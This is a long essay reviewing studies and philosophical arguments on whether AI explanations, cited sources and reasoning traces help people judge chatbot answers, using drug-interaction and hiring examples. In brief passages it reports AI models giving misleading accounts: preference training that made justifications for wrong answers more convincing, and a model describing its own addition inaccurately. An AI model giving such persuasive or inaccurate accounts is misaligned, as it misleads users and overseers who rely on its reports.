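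The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment, publishing their analysis plan before they collected data. They gave each of 308 people eight questions with two possible answers, along with prepared responses from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether the response included an explanation and whether it included links to sources. The last column below shows people's average accuracy across Theta's right and wrong answers.

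| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Own answer correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When shown only Theta's answer, people agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong without help.

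Kim and colleagues report that explanations made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, so people's accuracy improved a little, but the difference between the two increases was not significant. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, and that difference was significant.

A designer choosing between sources alone and sources with an explanation needs to know how accurate the chatbot is. By these figures, the combination leads to more correct answers when the chatbot is right more than about 57% of the time. At 90%, it leads to 74 correct answers in 100, compared with 69 for sources alone. But when the chatbot is wrong, people who also see an explanation are more likely to accept its answer.

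Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation, 65% wanted to ask a follow-up question. When it explained the wrong answer, only 28% did.

The links in this experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, but audits show that chatbots' citations don't always do so. Poor citations may do harm. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites earlier work in which citations could raise people's trust even when they supported the answer only weakly.

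Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. When an explanation for a wrong answer contained a contradiction, 69.7% of people agreed with the answer, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally in 3 of the 12 explanations, so those three questions may have differed in other ways too. Even if the contradictions caused the whole drop, most people still accepted the wrong answers despite them.

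### Showing people the model's reasoning

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested several kinds of explanation on people who could not easily check the answers. The participants were high-school graduates in five groups of 25. They were given mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

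| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The researchers conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and only two-sided arguments help. Their figures don't fit this conclusion well. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. Their judgements were correct 60.4% of the time, the same rate as in the two-sided group.

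Palod and colleagues also measure "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% in the group that saw only answers and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other four. The group shown two-sided arguments accepted wrong answers least often, which matters most when a mistake has serious consequences. But each percentage in the table comes from roughly 100 judgements, so chance alone could easily produce a seven-point difference between two groups.

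After each problem, participants rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the reasoning texts, even though the reasoning texts were more closely connected to how the answer was produced. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning before giving its answer, while a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the arguments afterwards.

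People's dislike of some reasoning texts may have helped them judge the answers. When they found a text unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87% and judged 56% correctly. A muddled text may be a sign that the model had difficulty with the question, and a tidy summary could hide that sign.

Training may hide such signs as well. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, sort a model's answers by whether they are right and whether a rater judges them correctly without seeing the model's justification. This gives four groups. The researchers then show raters the justifications and average their accuracy:

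verifiability = ¼ × (accuracy in group 1 + accuracy in group 2 + accuracy in group 3 + accuracy in group 4)

Because each group counts equally, a rater who accepts everything scores 0.5, however good the model is. Most of the raters were language models, and their judgements agreed moderately with people's in a small check.

Zhu and colleagues followed the model Tulu 3.1 8B through its training. They looked at its wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that raters had accepted without seeing a justification. When justifications were shown, raters caught 72% of these mistakes from the version before training on preferences between answers, and 60% from the version after it. They suggest that this training made the justifications for wrong answers more fluent. They also found that the most accurate of seven models tended to have among the lowest verifiability scores, mainly because raters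 had trouble judging these models' wrong answers.

Explanations also affect how sure people feel. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compares models' confidence with people's. According to Palod and colleagues, people who saw a model's default explanations overestimated its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues cite the same paper for the finding that explanations can raise confidence in a wrong answer even when they add no information.

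The format of a model's reasoning can affect how well people find mistakes in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats and planted an error in some of the texts. People did best with plain step-by-step reasoning, locating 95.5% of the planted errors and raising a false alarm on 7.7% of the correct texts. With the most popular format, which began with a plan and then carried it out, they located only 57.1% of the errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of the correct texts.

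Participants' opinions were sometimes more accurate. They most often named a format that splits the problem into smaller ones as the best for critical evaluation. With that format they located 90.5% of errors, though they also raised the most false alarms. All the original answers in this study were right, so it measures how well people find a faulty step, not whether they would accept fewer wrong answers.

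### The cost of checking

Fok and Weld argue that the results are mixed because an explanation helps with a decision only as far as it makes the answer easier to check. In their example, a system tells someone that there is a way through a maze and draws the path. Tracing the path takes her much less effort than searching the maze. If it crosses a wall, she ignores it and searches the maze herself, so she can benefit even from a system that solves fewer mazes than she does.

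By contrast, a program might predict whether a defendant will be arrested again and list age and past crimes as the main factors. A judge can learn something about the program from this list, but she can't use it to check the prediction.

On this account, an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. The line through the maze is useful even if the system found the route by another method. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to know how the system will behave on other mazes.

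Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from published experiments. In 21 of them, the explanations did not let people check the answer, and the team of person and system did not outperform both the person alone and the system alone. In five, including a maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), people could check the answer, and the team did outperform both. In the remaining three, including Bansal's two, the explanations did not help people check the answer, but the team outperformed both with or without them. The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already public, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

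An explanation may let people confirm one answer but not its opposite. For example, a path through a maze proves that the maze has a way through, but a path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that it has none. Similarly, Paxlovid's label can confirm that Paxlovid and verapamil interact, but no single page can confirm that nobody has reported an interaction. ChatGPT's mistaken reply that no interaction had been reported was therefore the kind that is hardest to check.

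Whether an explanation helps also depends on the question. If someone wants to know which of three exits is closest, a path to one exit is little help. Fok and Weld expect that the person would need the shortest path to each. Similarly, a patient who asks which blood-pressure drug is safest with Paxlovid would need evidence on the alternatives.

People also have to decide whether a check is worth the trouble. Roughly, it is worth it if:

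chance that the answer is wrong × harm from accepting it × chance that the check reveals the error > effort of checking

An explanation can affect both the effort of checking an answer and the reason to check it. A link to the right sentence reduces the effort. A fluent argument makes the answer seem less likely to be wrong, so people have less reason to check. That would explain why explanations and sources had different effects in the experiment with Theta.

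The clicks in that experiment fit this picture fairly well. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. People who did open one spent about twice as long on the question, 2.11 minutes instead of 1.08. When Theta was wrong, they still gave the correct answer less than half the time, 37%, compared with 24% for those who had links and ignored them. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may come from more careful people clicking more.

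Many more people looked at the evidence when it was easier to reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. Two passages of evidence were one click away on the same screen. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim and only three people never opened any. Participants used the evidence less when they also had an explanation in words, but went back to it when the explanation seemed flawed or insufficient.

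People probably read this much partly because it took less effort, but the tasks also differed. In early trials, Warren and colleagues asked people only to judge whether each claim was true, and some became so absorbed in the evidence that they ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and limited people to five minutes per claim.

Explanations seem to add little when people can already judge an answer without help. Zhu and colleagues had 19 students judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. The justifications showed no benefit, but the difference of about four judgements out of some 150 is too small to show clear harm. In a small study for *ReTrace* (2025), a tool that displays reasoning as a diagram, people judged answers correctly in 17 of 18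 cases with the raw text and in 16 or 17 of 18 with the diagrams. The questions were easy to verify, so there was almost no room for improvement.

The exam experiment is harder to fit into this account, because one might expect people who can't solve a problem to be unable to check the reasoning either. Yet participants who said they could not solve a problem judged the answer correctly 58.9% of the time when they saw the full reasoning, compared with 46.7% when they saw only the answer. Fok and Weld could plausibly reply that following a derivation takes less skill than finding one, but researchers would then need to measure how hard each check is before they look at the results. Otherwise, they could explain any success by saying that the check must have been easy.

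Some explanations help by explicitly stating that an answer is weak. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of answers to the same question. In each pair, the better answer drew on relevant passages, while the other covered only one aspect of the topic or came from the model's memory. People chose the better answer as more trustworthy in 84 of 300 comparisons. This rose to 165 of 300 when the researchers added explanations, such as a list of supporting passages for one answer and a note that the other had "no traceable origin".

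That is a large improvement, but every explanation in the study was true, because the researchers knew which answer was weak and why. A real system would have to work this out itself, and a false explanation could steer people towards the worse answer just as effectively. Only 21 people took part, and six of them did all five sets of questions. People still failed to prefer the better answer in 45% of comparisons. Some said, for example, that the other answer was more practical or that subjective questions need no sources.

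### When is it a mistake to accept a wrong answer?

Researchers usually count every accepted wrong answer as overreliance. Fok and Weld object that this judges people by luck. If someone who is right 60% of the time isn't sure of an answer, she should accept the one given by a system that is right 99.999% of the time, and she hasn't misjudged anything on the rare occasion when the system is wrong. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate if a person accepts advice when she can expect the system to do better than she would, and rejects it otherwise.

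Kim and colleagues did not tell participants that Theta was wrong half the time. They introduced it as using technology similar to ChatGPT's, so a person who has had good experiences with ChatGPT could sensibly defer to it on a hard question. Some of what the researchers count as overreliance may therefore be a reasonable policy that failed in an artificial setting.

The objection doesn't excuse accepting the claim about Brazil, because anyone could have seen it was wrong by comparing the two population figures. It also doesn't help a patient who takes two drugs together, because the outcome is what matters to her, even if it was reasonable to believe the chatbot.

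### Making people think first

If people don't check because a ready-made answer is convenient, a designer can make the answer less convenient to accept. Researchers call such measures *cognitive forcing*. *VArify* (2026) lists three forms: delaying the answer, asking people for their own judgement first, and prompting them to consider risks and alternatives. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the idea in *To Trust or to Think*. According to later researchers' summaries of the results, such measures can reduce overreliance, but they take effort and don't make people better at telling good advice from bad. Palod and colleagues report that Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) found much the same in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, which tested several measures with language models.

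People who become more sceptical of everything also reject more right answers. Suppose a delay lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers by 10 points each. If the model is right 80 times in 100, people lose 8 correct decisions and gain 2. If it is right 50 times in 100, they lose 5 and gain 5. As with persuasion, the result depends on the model's accuracy, and the gap between the two acceptance rates, R and W, stays the same.

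People who decide first can still be influenced by the model's reasoning. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people played hiring managers. For each of 40 candidates, they made a decision, saw an AI recommendation and then made a final decision. The buttons stayed inactive for five seconds each time, and participants earned money for correct decisions.

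For the first 20 candidates, people and the AI had the same information, ratings of education and experience. For the other 20, people also had a rating of personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The researchers told them the AI did not have this rating. On these 20 candidates, people who saw none of the AI's reasoning agreed with its recommendation 77.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% for those who saw a short version and 81.7% for those who saw a long one.

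The extra rating improved people's accuracy by 18.2 points when they saw no reasoning, by 16.2 with the short version and by 15.0 with the long one. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning led people to make less use of what they knew and the AI did not. The rise in agreement supports this. The shrinking gains are weaker evidence, because they are measured from the first 20 candidates to the last 20, and reasoning had already modestly improved decisions about the first 20, which by itself makes the later gain smaller. Everyone in the experiment decided first, so it can't show how much worse people would have done if they hadn't.

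Another way to keep people thinking is to give them evidence for and against an answer and let them draw the conclusion. Fok and Weld count this as cognitive forcing. The two-sided arguments in the exam experiment come close to it, although people there also saw the AI's answer. Unlike a delay, such arguments can direct attention to a particular weakness.

However, arguments against an answer depend on the model having information about the answer's weakness. An argument against the claim that Paxlovid and verapamil don't interact would have to mention ritonavir or the liver enzyme it blocks. A model without this information might produce only a general caution about combining medicines. Zhu and colleagues found a similar limit when they tried to make justifications more useful. Rewording the justifications or adding expressions of doubt did not help raters catch errors, but new information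 did. This information came from comparing the answer with other attempts at the same problem for mathematics, and from an outside fact-check for factual questions.

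## Does trust need an explanation at all?

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, note that people have trusted paracetamol for decades although researchers still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. A patient might take the same view of a chatbot and ask only how often it is right. Other philosophers would say that she can rely on the chatbot in this way but not trust it. Most of these philosophers were thinking of systems that diagnose, rank or predict, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to a language model's answers.

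### Trust as knowing how and why

Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, argues that a good record is not enough for trust. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person trusts someone with a task only if she has good reason to believe that he is competent and that he would act on her behalf.
2. Acting on her behalf includes doing the task in a way, and for reasons, that fit her interests and values.
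3. She therefore needs some insight into how and why he does it.
4. Deep learning systems do not give her that insight.
5. So she has no adequate grounds for trusting such a system, however reliable it is.

The second premise comes from an example about a broker. An investor who cares about climate change gives him money, and he earns her a good return from coal and oil companies. Although he was competent and stole nothing, she could reasonably feel betrayed if he knew her views. A customer who relies on a barista to make the right coffee needs much less from the barista than the investor needs from her broker.

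Von Eschenbach does not require an explanation to describe every calculation. A patient can trust her doctor without studying biochemistry, so long as she understands that the doctor's decision is competent and serves her interests.

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether Paxlovid and verapamil interact, and it correctly says they do. No way of reaching that answer conflicts with her values, so how the chatbot reached it matters to her only as evidence of competence. But if she asks which blood-pressure drug to request from her doctor, the way the chatbot chooses could conflict with her values, because a developer might have trained it to favour a sponsor's drugs. Even if the recommended drug worked well, she could feel betrayed, as the investor did.

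The third step is the weakest. An investor can learn from an audited list of holdings that her broker avoids coal, even if she doesn't know his reasons. Similarly, an auditor could ask the chatbot a thousand questions about blood pressure and count how often it recommends the sponsor's drugs.

Von Eschenbach allows that a patient can trust an AI system indirectly, by trusting the people, institutions and machines around it as a whole. She trusts her doctor, who trusts a technician, who presumably understands the explanations that XAI provides. With a language model, there may be nobody at the end of this chain who understands why it gave a particular answer. A patient who asks a chatbot at home has no doctor or technician to rely on and has to decide whether to trust the company behind it.

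### Trust as a record of being right

The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine has long managed without the kind of understanding people now demand from AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors have also harmed patients with treatments that had a convincing theory behind them. London's argument has these steps:

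1. Wrong diagnoses and recommendations harm patients.
2. A more accurate system makes fewer of them.
3. In much of medicine, nobody knows enough about the underlying causes to explain why a recommendation works.
4. In those areas, hospitals should therefore put accuracy before explainability.

Buijsman (2023) objects in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* that London compares AI with aspirin, a treatment, when an AI system that recommends aspirin is doing part of the doctor's job. A doctor who can't explain how aspirin works can still say why she prescribed it, for example because it did well in trials on similar patients.

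This is a fair distinction, but the doctor's reason is a record of success. A nurse could similarly defend using a chatbot by saying it answered 98% of test questions about drug interactions correctly.

*Computational reliabilism*, which Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed for computer simulations in 2018, gives this idea a philosophical basis. Durán and Karin Jongsma later applied it to medical AI. According to Buijsman (2026) in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, they hold that researchers can justifiably believe a system's results if the process behind them gives trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence for this includes test scores, how people built and maintained the system, and what experts know about the subject. A program that scores people for criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on a test but would still fail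 this standard, because experts know that the shape of a face is not a reliable sign of crime.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation tools lead to a regress, because a person who doubts the system has to trust the tool that explains it, and would then need another explanation for that tool. Buijsman replies that people can test whether a tool describes a system correctly without explaining the tool. For example, if a tool rates the word "verapamil" as having no effect on an answer, anyone can replace the word and see whether the answer changes.

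Believing a result is also different from acting on it. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Durán and Jongsma think even a reliable algorithm's output should rarely be a doctor's only reason for a diagnosis or treatment. If a chatbot is right 98% of the time, a doctor may reasonably believe its answer that two drugs are safe together but still want to check before prescribing them, because if the answer is wrong, the patient's blood pressure could fall dangerously.

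### What would count as a record for a chatbot?

A drug trial tests one substance, at stated doses, for a stated condition. A chatbot answers questions of every kind, so its record depends on which questions the tester groups together. Suppose a test includes 900 questions about established drugs, of which the chatbot gets 98% right, and 100 about recently approved drugs, of which it gets 60% right:

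overall accuracy = (882 + 60) ÷ 1,000 = 94.2%

Someone who asks about a new drug has a 40% chance of getting a wrong answer, while the published figure suggests about 6%. In December 2021, the Paxlovid question was about a new drug, but it was also about drug interactions and blood pressure, and the chatbot might have a different record for each. Critics of reliabilism call this the *generality problem*, because any single answer belongs to many groups and the theory includes no rule for choosing which group's record to use.

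A tester could make the groups of questions narrower, but each group would still need enough questions to give good evidence about the error rate. If a chatbot's true error rate were 1%, it would answer 300 questions in a row correctly only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). So 300 correct answers in a row are decent evidence of an error rate below 1% for that kind of question. Testing fifty kinds of question this way would require 15,000 answers, and someone would have to know the correct answer to each question.

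The company may then change the model. Results from the old version are still some evidence about the new one, but how much depends on what changed, and users often can't find that out, as Ceylan and colleagues discovered with GPT-5.

People who keep their own informal record may notice a change too late. Buijsman describes an experiment by Nicolas Spatola (2024) in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot's help. Those who saw only answers relied on it more than those who also saw explanations. When the chatbot became less accurate, they relied on it just as much as before.

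A track record is still useful. A hospital can keep a chatbot on a fixed version, limit it to drug interactions and retest it after every update, which brings it much closer to a drug that has passed a trial. The reliabilist argument is strong for a tool like that, but it gives little support to someone who trusts a general chatbot about verapamil because it answered French grammar questions well.

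London's second premise has another gap, because an accurate system prevents mistakes only if people use it well. In an experiment that Buijsman cites, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time alone and 53.9% with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their first answer when the system's answer was different. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* adds that doctors may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't. A hospital therefore needs a record of how well the people and the system perform together.

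Buijsman thinks good explanations would improve that joint record. He admits that the feature scores researchers have tested made little difference, so he is partly hoping that better explanations would help more. He also accepts that if an opaque system with people in charge gives better results than an explainable one, the argument from outcomes favours the opaque system.

### Justifying a decision without knowing what caused it

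Babic and colleagues instead distinguish a *motivating reason*, which moves someone to act, from a *normative reason*, which counts in favour of the action. In one of their examples, a man gives blood because he wants a free test for an infection he fears he has. The free test is his motivating reason, but it doesn't justify putting patients at risk when he could see his doctor.

They compare AI with a court. An appeals judge reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion and usually ignores what privately moved him. In their view, people affected by an AI system's decision likewise need normative reasons:

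1. Whether a decision is acceptable depends on the normative reasons for it.
2. People can give and assess those reasons without knowing what happened inside the system.
3. So people can trust a reliable system whose decisions they can justify, even if nobody can explain how it reached them.

Suppose an algorithm ranks 100 patients waiting for a kidney. The first 50 are white, in their fifties and in poor health, and the last 50 are black, in their twenties and in good health. Even without knowing how the algorithm works, people can see that this ranking is very hard to justify.

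Another of their examples weakens the argument. They imagine a transparent and otherwise fair algorithm that lowers the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car. Anyone who learned this would trust the algorithm less, so understanding a system is not sufficient for trust. But people would find the fault because the algorithm is transparent. If it were opaque, a hospital might give a patient an excellent medical justification for a low rank that was actually due to his car. An audit of many patients would catch this only if the auditor had recorded which cars they drove.

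The comparison with courts has a similar limit. Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal, even if the judge's written reasons were good. If a developer trained a chatbot to recommend a sponsor's drug, that would be much like a bribe.

A normative reason for a factual answer is evidence that the answer is true. A pharmacist can justify a chatbot's answer that Paxlovid and verapamil interact by pointing out that the ritonavir in Paxlovid blocks the enzyme that breaks down verapamil. She can do this without knowing anything about the chatbot, but the evidence also makes it unnecessary to trust the chatbot. Justifying one answer therefore does little to show whether to believe the next one. Babic and colleagues also require reliability, so they need a record that covers the next question.

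Their account works better for the decision to use a chatbot at all. A hospital might reason that night staff would otherwise have no quick source of information, that the errors it found in testing were mostly unnecessary warnings, and that a pharmacist reviews every prescription in the morning. People can debate each of these points. Babic and colleagues doubt that machines should write such justifications, because deciding between competing values requires moral judgement. So a justification written by the chatbot itself would not be enough for the hospital.

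### Does a model have reasons to report?

Some philosophers think XAI should give reasons too. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) imagine a hiring system that ranks April, a black woman, last among the applicants. If the system decides alone, there may be nobody to blame for discriminating against her. They would often put a person in charge of the decision, in this case a manager called Herbert. But Herbert can only be responsible if he is in a position to know what he is doing, so he needs an explanation of the system's recommendation. They think explanations that give reasons are especially suitable for this when he and the system disagree.

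Disagreement matters because each side may have information the other lacks. A doctor might know that her patient stopped taking verapamil last week, while a chatbot has information about the drug that replaced it. If the chatbot's answer is only "safe" or "unsafe", she can't combine its information with her own.

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that black-box models lack the kind of reasons that a reason explanation gives. Some philosophers think such an explanation describes the mental states that led to a decision, but Graff finds it unclear how a model's internal states could amount to treating something as a point in favour. Others think it shows why the decision looked right to the decision-maker, which requires recognisable beliefs and concerns, and someone who can accurately answer questions about them. Graff would call XAI's outputs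 causal explanations, and warns that describing them as reasons could make people rely on them too much.

A language model complicates this because, unlike a list of feature scores, it can produce fluent answers to questions about its reasons. But Graff requires those answers to be accurate, and the evidence on self-explanations is mixed. For example, Claude's explanation of how it did an addition described carrying the 1, when the model had combined an estimate of the sum with a last digit.

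Herbert may not need the system to have reasons. If a test shows that April's rank depended on her postcode, that is a causal explanation, and Herbert can judge for himself that a postcode is a bad reason to reject her. Baum and colleagues would get most of what they want for responsibility, and Graff could accept the description, though they would still disagree about whether to call the postcode the *system's* reason.

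### Human experts are opaque too

People often can't say what caused their own decisions, and patients take a doctor's advice without examining how her brain produced it. Inkeri Koskinen and Uwe Peters have debated whether this comparison between people and AI justifies trust in science that uses AI. Koskinen's position, which Peters quotes and answers in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), is that science depends on trust between researchers, and that a researcher who sorts data must be able to explain the criteria on request. Sorting involves choices that depend on values, she argues, and a researcher who uses an opaque tool can't vouch for those choices, so her colleagues have no rational basis for trusting her about them.

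Peters replies with a dilemma. If Koskinen wants an accurate account of everything that produced a classification, no human scientist can give one, so nobody could trust any scientist. If she wants less than that, opacity alone is no objection to AI. He imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She points to the plaques, describes her training on thousands of scans and says her past diagnoses were highly accurate. Peters thinks an opaque model with a good XAI tool could in principle offer the same kinds of support.

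He doesn't think accuracy is enough, though. Relevant experts should also verify the model, scientists should help design it, and developers should monitor and constrain it. Its explanations should be understandable, consistent and "sufficiently faithful". He admits that current methods may have a long way to go.

The dilemma shows that Koskinen can't demand complete transparency, but not that the same three statements are equally good evidence from a person and from a model. We know from experience roughly how human skill carries over from one case to another. A pharmacist who can explain how ritonavir affects verapamil almost certainly knows that ritonavir is in Paxlovid. Nobody can safely assume this of a language model, because its mistakes often don't follow the same pattern.

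*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* describes another difference. When people give reasons for a decision, they often regulate their later behaviour to match. A radiologist who says that she looks for plaques has committed herself to looking for them next time, and her colleagues can hold her to it. A chatbot's explanation can influence later answers in the same conversation, but it doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model may break the rule it gave when a new conversation starts.

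Some of this difference may be temporary. Developers could train a model to follow the principles it states, and researchers could measure whether it does. Mayne and colleagues did something similar when they tested whether explanations helped predict a model's answers to similar cases.

### When an explanation would add something

Even if trust sometimes needs no explanation, an explanation might still improve it. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a post on a statistics blog, lists two ways an explanation can help someone make a decision. It can directly indicate how likely the answer is to be right, or help the person get more out of information they already have.

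Here is an invented example of the first way. A chatbot is right about 90% of interaction questions. It names the enzyme involved in 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The chance that an answer is right if it names an enzyme is:

(0.9 × 0.8) ÷ (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 97%

If the answer doesn't name an enzyme, the chance that it's right drops to 69%. But if right and wrong answers name an enzyme equally often, the chance stays at 90%, however convincing the pharmacology sounds. Someone has to measure how often right and wrong answers name one, so this use of explanations depends on a record, just as London's argument does.

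The second way requires no such record. A pharmacist may notice that the argument about calcium channels leaves out ritonavir, but most patients would not. So whether an explanation supports warranted trust depends partly on what the reader knows.

### If you can check the answer, why explain it?

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, sorts AI outputs by whether anyone can verify them. If a program says that a mole is cancerous, a biopsy can verify this, and Robbins thinks an explanation then has no ethical value. A chess move can be judged by whether it helps win the game, and nothing of moral importance is at stake. But nobody can verify that an applicant is the *best* candidate, since a rejected one might have been better. In that case, he says, people need to evaluate the considerations behind the choice.

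He argues that XAI can't supply them. Developers use machine learning because it finds patterns that people can't put into words, so nobody can tell whether an explanation in words is a good one, just as nobody could judge a translation from a language nobody knows. He compares using XAI on a hiring system to asking an outside committee to guess why the real committee chose someone, without speaking to it. He concludes that XAI has no ethical value. It can still suggest hypotheses to researchers, such as an unexpected feature of cancerous moles, because they will test those anyway.

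Robbins counts generated text among the outputs that nobody can verify as correct, because a text succeeds if it serves its purpose. But he adds that people can and must verify the assertions in it. "Paxlovid and verapamil interact" is such an assertion, so on his account the patient should check the label instead of relying on an explanation. "Amlodipine is the best drug for you" is closer to choosing the best candidate, and he would expect XAI not to help with that.

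The mole example shows a problem with the first half of his argument. A doctor orders a biopsy when the program reports cancer, but she may well not order one when it reports a harmless mole. If the program missed a cancer, nobody discovers it until it has grown. Similarly, a patient who reads that no interaction exists has little reason to look further. An explanation could help her decide whether to check, even though the check would settle the question without an explanation.

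The comparison with translation is also too pessimistic. Someone who knows no German can test a translated recipe by baking the cake. Anthropic's researchers did something similar when they replaced "Texas" with "California" inside Claude and got "Sacramento". Such tests show that people can sometimes tell a better explanation from a worse one, but they cover only small parts of a model's behaviour, so they don't show that XAI can reveal everything behind a choice of candidate.

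In an earlier paper from 2019, Robbins argued more boldly that people can use an explanation only if they know which considerations are acceptable, and that if they know that, they could write the rules themselves instead of using machine learning. Buijsman answers that people recognise good driving without being able to write rules for it. Babic and colleagues answer that a law school might know it should consider only grades and test scores, and still want a model to find the best way to weigh them.

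### What evidence could settle

Suppose two philosophers agree that a chatbot gets 99 in 100 interaction questions right, that nobody can explain how, and that a night-shift nurse should use it. One says the nurse trusts it, and the other, following von Eschenbach, says the nurse merely relies on it. They mean different things by "trust", so no experiment will settle their disagreement. But the meaning they choose affects what evidence they ask for. If trust includes a belief that someone is acting on the nurse's behalf, the nurse needs evidence about the company as well as test scores.

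Koskinen and Peters also disagree partly about meaning, since they set different standards for how much a researcher must be able to account for. But researchers can test Peters's claim that combining several XAI methods can show which features caused a result. They can also measure how well a chatbot's record on one kind of question predicts its accuracy on another, and test whether calling an explanation a "reason" makes people rely on it more, as Graff fears.

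Other disagreements are about what people owe each other. Babic and colleagues think giving reasons to a patient who has lost a place in the queue can be a way of respecting her, even if it changes neither the decision nor her chances. Someone who cares only about outcomes could accept every experimental result and still think the hospital should spend its time treating patients rather than giving reasons.

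## Which explanations do designers owe, and to whom?

A hospital that decides it owes people an explanation of its chatbot has to tell them different things, because the nurse who types in a question and the engineer who maintains the software don't need the same information. Zednik bases his framework on this difference, starting from Humphreys' idea that a system is opaque only relative to a person. He asks what role someone has in relation to a system, which question that role leads them to ask, and what kind of answer would settle it.

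### Six roles around a loan program

The roles and the following example come from a 2018 paper by Richard Tomsett and colleagues. A bank trains a program on earlier customers' income, age and home address, and on whether they repaid their loans. When someone new applies, the program estimates the risk of lending to her.

| Role | In the bank | What they need to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Creators | Engineers who design, train and maintain the program | Which internal variables lead from the data to the estimate |
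| Operators | Tellers who enter the data and receive the output | That a date of birth goes in as year, month, day |
| Executors | Back-office staff who decide on the loan | That an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk |
| Decision-subjects | The applicant | Which factors contributed to the decision |
| Data-subjects | Earlier customers whose data trained the program | Which of their personal data the training material contains |
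| Examiners | Regulators, auditors and lawyers | Whether the program treats a foreign place of birth as a sign of risk |

Each gap in knowledge hinders a particular job. A teller who enters the date in the wrong order gets a meaningless estimate, however much she knows about credit. A regulator who can't tell whether the program penalises foreign-born applicants can't sanction the bank for it. Zednik therefore thinks it may be better to speak of many black box problems than of one.

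### What, why, how and where

Zednik describes the knowledge each role needs using four questions from David Marr, a vision researcher who set out in 1982 how to explain systems that process information. Marr meant these systems to include brains and machines as simple as a supermarket cash register. Like a brain, a trained network turns inputs into outputs by steps that no person wrote down.

A *what* question is about which output the program gives for each input. The answer is a function:

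RISK = f(INCOME, DATE OF BIRTH, ADDRESS)

The words in capitals are variables inside the program. Outside it, people's real circumstances go together in some way with their real chance of failing to repay:

actual risk = f′(income, age, address)

A *why* question is about the relation between f, the program's behaviour, and f′, a regularity in the world. Someone answers it by showing that f tracks f′. This is narrower than the everyday "why". A customer who asks why the bank refused her usually wants to know what made the difference in her case, and may also want to know whether the refusal was fair.

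An old and probably invented story illustrates Zednik's point. A neural network was trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks in photographs, but it learned to recognise the weather instead, because all the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under cloud. Nobody could have detected the problem from its accuracy on those photographs, since it classified them correctly. An attribution map would probably have highlighted the clouds. But to understand why clouds mattered, an officer would have to know how the army had collected the photographs, and the network doesn't contain that information.

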